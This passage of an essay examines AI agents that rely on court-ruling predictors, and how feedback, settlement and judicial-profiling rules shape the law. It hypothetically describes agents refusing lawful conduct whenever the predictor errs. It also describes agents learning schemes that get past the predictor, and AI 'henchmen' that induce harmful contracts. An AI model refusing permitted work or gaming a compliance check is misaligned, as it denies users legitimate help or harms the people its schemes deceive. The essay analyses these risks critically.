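2. No customer has a reason to sue over it.
3. No court rules on it.
4. The developer retrains the predictor on new rulings, none of which concern the short notice.
5. The forecast stays at 30%, and the agents go on refusing.

After ten years, nearly all companies use a long notice. If somebody sues over a short one, a jury might find it unreasonable because it is so unusual. The predictor's forecast was wrong at first, but it might become correct because companies made the error common practice.

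The opposite error is easier to correct. If the predictor wrongly clears an unlawful kind of recording, agents will use it, some customers will sue, and the rulings will show up in the training data. This correction works only for violations that victims notice. Over time, such a system would keep refusing needlessly and clearing well-hidden harm.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on incomplete outcomes of this kind can lead to the worst result the model allows. In terms of lending, their proof uses two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender's simple model can rate the groups equally or favor the second, but it can't favor the first. With complete information, it would rate them equally. But if the model favors the second group even slightly, the lender lends only to that group and sees only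 that group's repayments. After retraining, the model favors the second group as much as it can, even though the applicants' behavior never changes.

The proposed remedy assigns each rejected applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities and trains the model against the worst case in that range. This limits the model's error, and the limit shrinks as the lender observes more outcomes or narrows the ranges. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with complete information. A legal predictor would benefit less, because the range of plausible probabilities may be very wide for conduct that no court has considered.

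Another remedy is to check some rejected options. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses AI systems that screen out options with low scores and so never learn whether the scores were right. It proposes auditing rejected options at a known rate that doesn't depend on the scores. A lender can do this by approving a few applicants at random. An agent shouldn't break the law at random to learn how courts would rule, but lawyers could review, say, 1% of its refusals. Their opinions would correct obvious errors like the one about the short notice, but would not create precedents, so doubtful questions would still need a court.

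The problem becomes more serious as more activity goes through such agents. While many companies still rely on human judgment, some of them will use the short notice, and courts will eventually hear about it. If nearly all companies use agents with the same predictor, that source of correction disappears.

### How predictable the law should be

Stiglitz sees benefits in better forecasts of court rulings. People can obey the law only if they know what it requires, and two sides that expect the same ruling can settle without paying for a trial. But he argues that relying too heavily on forecasts would slow legal change, because courts can reconsider old rules only when somebody brings a case.

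Stiglitz's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the challengers, had doubted that a majority of the justices would overturn the precedent that allowed segregation. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on past decisions would probably have predicted a loss. Because the challengers went ahead despite their doubts, he expects forecasts to make such cases rarer but not eliminate them.

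Less famous cases may matter more in total. Courts mostly adapt the law in small steps, by explaining why an earlier decision doesn't fit new facts. Each settlement removes a chance to do this and leaves others one fewer opinion to learn from. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer disputes over electronic consumer contracts, which hampered the law's development. Predictors would also have less to learn from, so their forecasts might get worse until people misjudged their chances more often and went back to court, but Stiglitz doesn't assume that this balance would be healthy.

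The legal system may already be slowing down for other reasons. *When Common Law Ages* (2024) studies citations in two centuries of US judicial opinions and finds that courts have relied more on precedent as precedents have accumulated.

Lera and colleagues' results suggest that forecasts might have only a limited effect on settlement. In their data, richer information improved forecasts mainly for cases that were already fairly clear and did little for the hardest ones, so the parties to hard cases would still have reason to litigate. This is less reassuring for cases like *Brown*, where a model could be confident and wrong.

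Law-following agents could slow legal change more than forecasts for litigants do, because they would prevent the conduct that leads to a dispute. Kolt warns that if AI also made enforcement nearly perfect, people who wanted to challenge a law might face punishment before they could make their case.

Designers can reduce this effect by separating the chance that an action is illegal from the chance of losing a lawsuit. The *Brown* plaintiffs broke no law by suing, however poor their chances looked. US court rules allow lawyers to make nonfrivolous arguments for changing existing law. An agent should therefore be willing to help with a lawsuit that has a 95% chance of failing, and it should tell its user the odds.

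The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes a more basic case for uncertainty in *Code-Driven Law* (2020). She argues that people can always dispute what a legal text means, because words such as "reasonable" allow more than one reading. She considers this essential to the rule of law because a citizen can contest the government's interpretation, and an independent court has to choose between the readings and give reasons. Rules written in computer code remove this opportunity by fixing the interpretation in advance.

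That chapter discusses legal rules written in code, not judgment prediction, but a compliance oracle that nobody could challenge would have a similar effect. The user would face a fixed answer before any court had considered the arguments. In a passage that Stiglitz quotes, Hildebrandt also criticizes prediction directly, writing that it feeds on legal argument but "does not add its own arguments". She does not argue for maximum uncertainty, however, and COHUBICOL, the research project she leads, treats both contestability and predictability as central to the rule of law. An agent's users and the people its actions affect therefore need a way to challenge a forecast by taking it to a person who can overrule it.

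### How courts and legislatures can respond

Courts can reject a scheme that agents have learned to get past a predictor. If thousands of agents adopt the same doubtful fee because forecasts favor it, the harm becomes much more visible, and a judge may look harder at the purpose of the law and rule against the fee. The forecast would then be wrong partly because agents relied on it. Legislatures can also prohibit the scheme with a new statute, though usually only for future conduct.

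O'Keefe and colleagues also propose letting people cancel disadvantageous contracts that an AI henchman induced them to sign, as people already can when another party's fraud led them to sign. Under their proposal, courts could also set aside government directives that such agents issue. An agent would then gain less from a deal that had fooled its predictor, provided that the victim found out and objected.

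Stiglitz proposes that courts control how predictable they are by managing the information they release. Federal appeal courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges, and they announce the judges' names at different times. The D.C. Circuit does so about two months before oral argument, which it hoped would encourage settlements. The Eighth Circuit gives about a month's notice, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the argument. Late disclosure makes a pending case harder to forecast and leaves less time to pressure the judges. It doesn't affect an agent that is still deciding what to do, because nobody has assigned a panel yet.

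Courts could also stop revealing who wrote an opinion or who disagreed with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes one unsigned judgment without dissents, and Germany's constitutional court published no dissents until 1971. Without individual votes, a model like Stiglitz's would have nothing to train on. He acknowledges that this would be a dramatic step for the United States and might change how judges decide. He also distinguishes unsigned opinions from unexplained ones. A court that withholds names but gives full reasons makes its judges harder to profile and still tells people what the law requires.

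France instead restricted the use of judges' names. Its 2019 ban covers data that identify judges or court clerks, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. The ban applies whether profiling their work is the aim of reusing the data or only a "result". This could matter for language models, which may learn a judge's habits from published rulings even if their developers never intended it.

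The government's original bill did not contain the ban. The Senate added it with the government's support, according to FICPI (2019), an international federation of patent attorneys. Supporters feared that profiles based on questionable correlations would put pressure on judges and threaten their independence. The ban does not cover other kinds of analysis. In the Legal Futures article *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”*, a Paris lawyer said it would have little effect on companies that already analyzed French rulings, since panels of several judges make most decisions.

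In 2026 French lawmakers considered going further with Article 10 of a criminal justice bill, which would have hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks in all rulings released as open data. The article was meant to prevent people from profiling court staff with generative AI, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In June the house adopted two amendments that deleted the article: K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), *Amendement N° 26*, and Houlié (2026), *Amendement N° 6*. Houlié argued that removing the names would make rulings harder to understand and case law harder to analyze. Deleting the article left the 2019 ban as it was.

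### One ruling and every agent

A trial judge's ruling normally binds only the parties to the case. Other people hear about it gradually, and their lawyers may advise them to wait for the appeal. If AI agents all followed the latest ruling, they would all change their behavior overnight.

This would give a single judge unusual power and make that judge a target. If a ruling saves $10 for each of a million agents' principals, it is worth $10 million to them together, far more than most people could gain by corrupting an ordinary case. O'Keefe and colleagues expect pressure on judges to use this power as agents take on more important work.

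Their proposal to start such disputes before a randomly drawn panel has a precedent in election law. Congress requires three-judge panels for certain election cases because, in its view, these decisions need "an unusual degree of public acceptance". Drawing judges at random from the whole country would also prevent a company from choosing a sympathetic judge for its test case.

A panel of three judges would be less likely than a single judge to adopt an eccentric view. If one judge in five holds such a view and the judges vote independently, it has a 20% chance of prevailing before a single judge and about a 10% chance before a panel. But a panel gives no protection against a mistake that most judges share. If 60% of judges hold a wrong view, a panel raises its chance of prevailing from 60% to about 65%.

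Designers can help by having the predictor forecast the appeal court's ruling, so that one trial decision counts as evidence rather than becoming a new rule for every agent. This does not limit the power of whoever runs the predictor. Kolt expects most agents to depend on a handful of underlying models and warns of a "legal monoculture", in which agents share the same values and errors. If most agents used one company's predictor, an error in interpreting a new ruling could spread as far as a judge's mistake, and the people affected could not appeal it.
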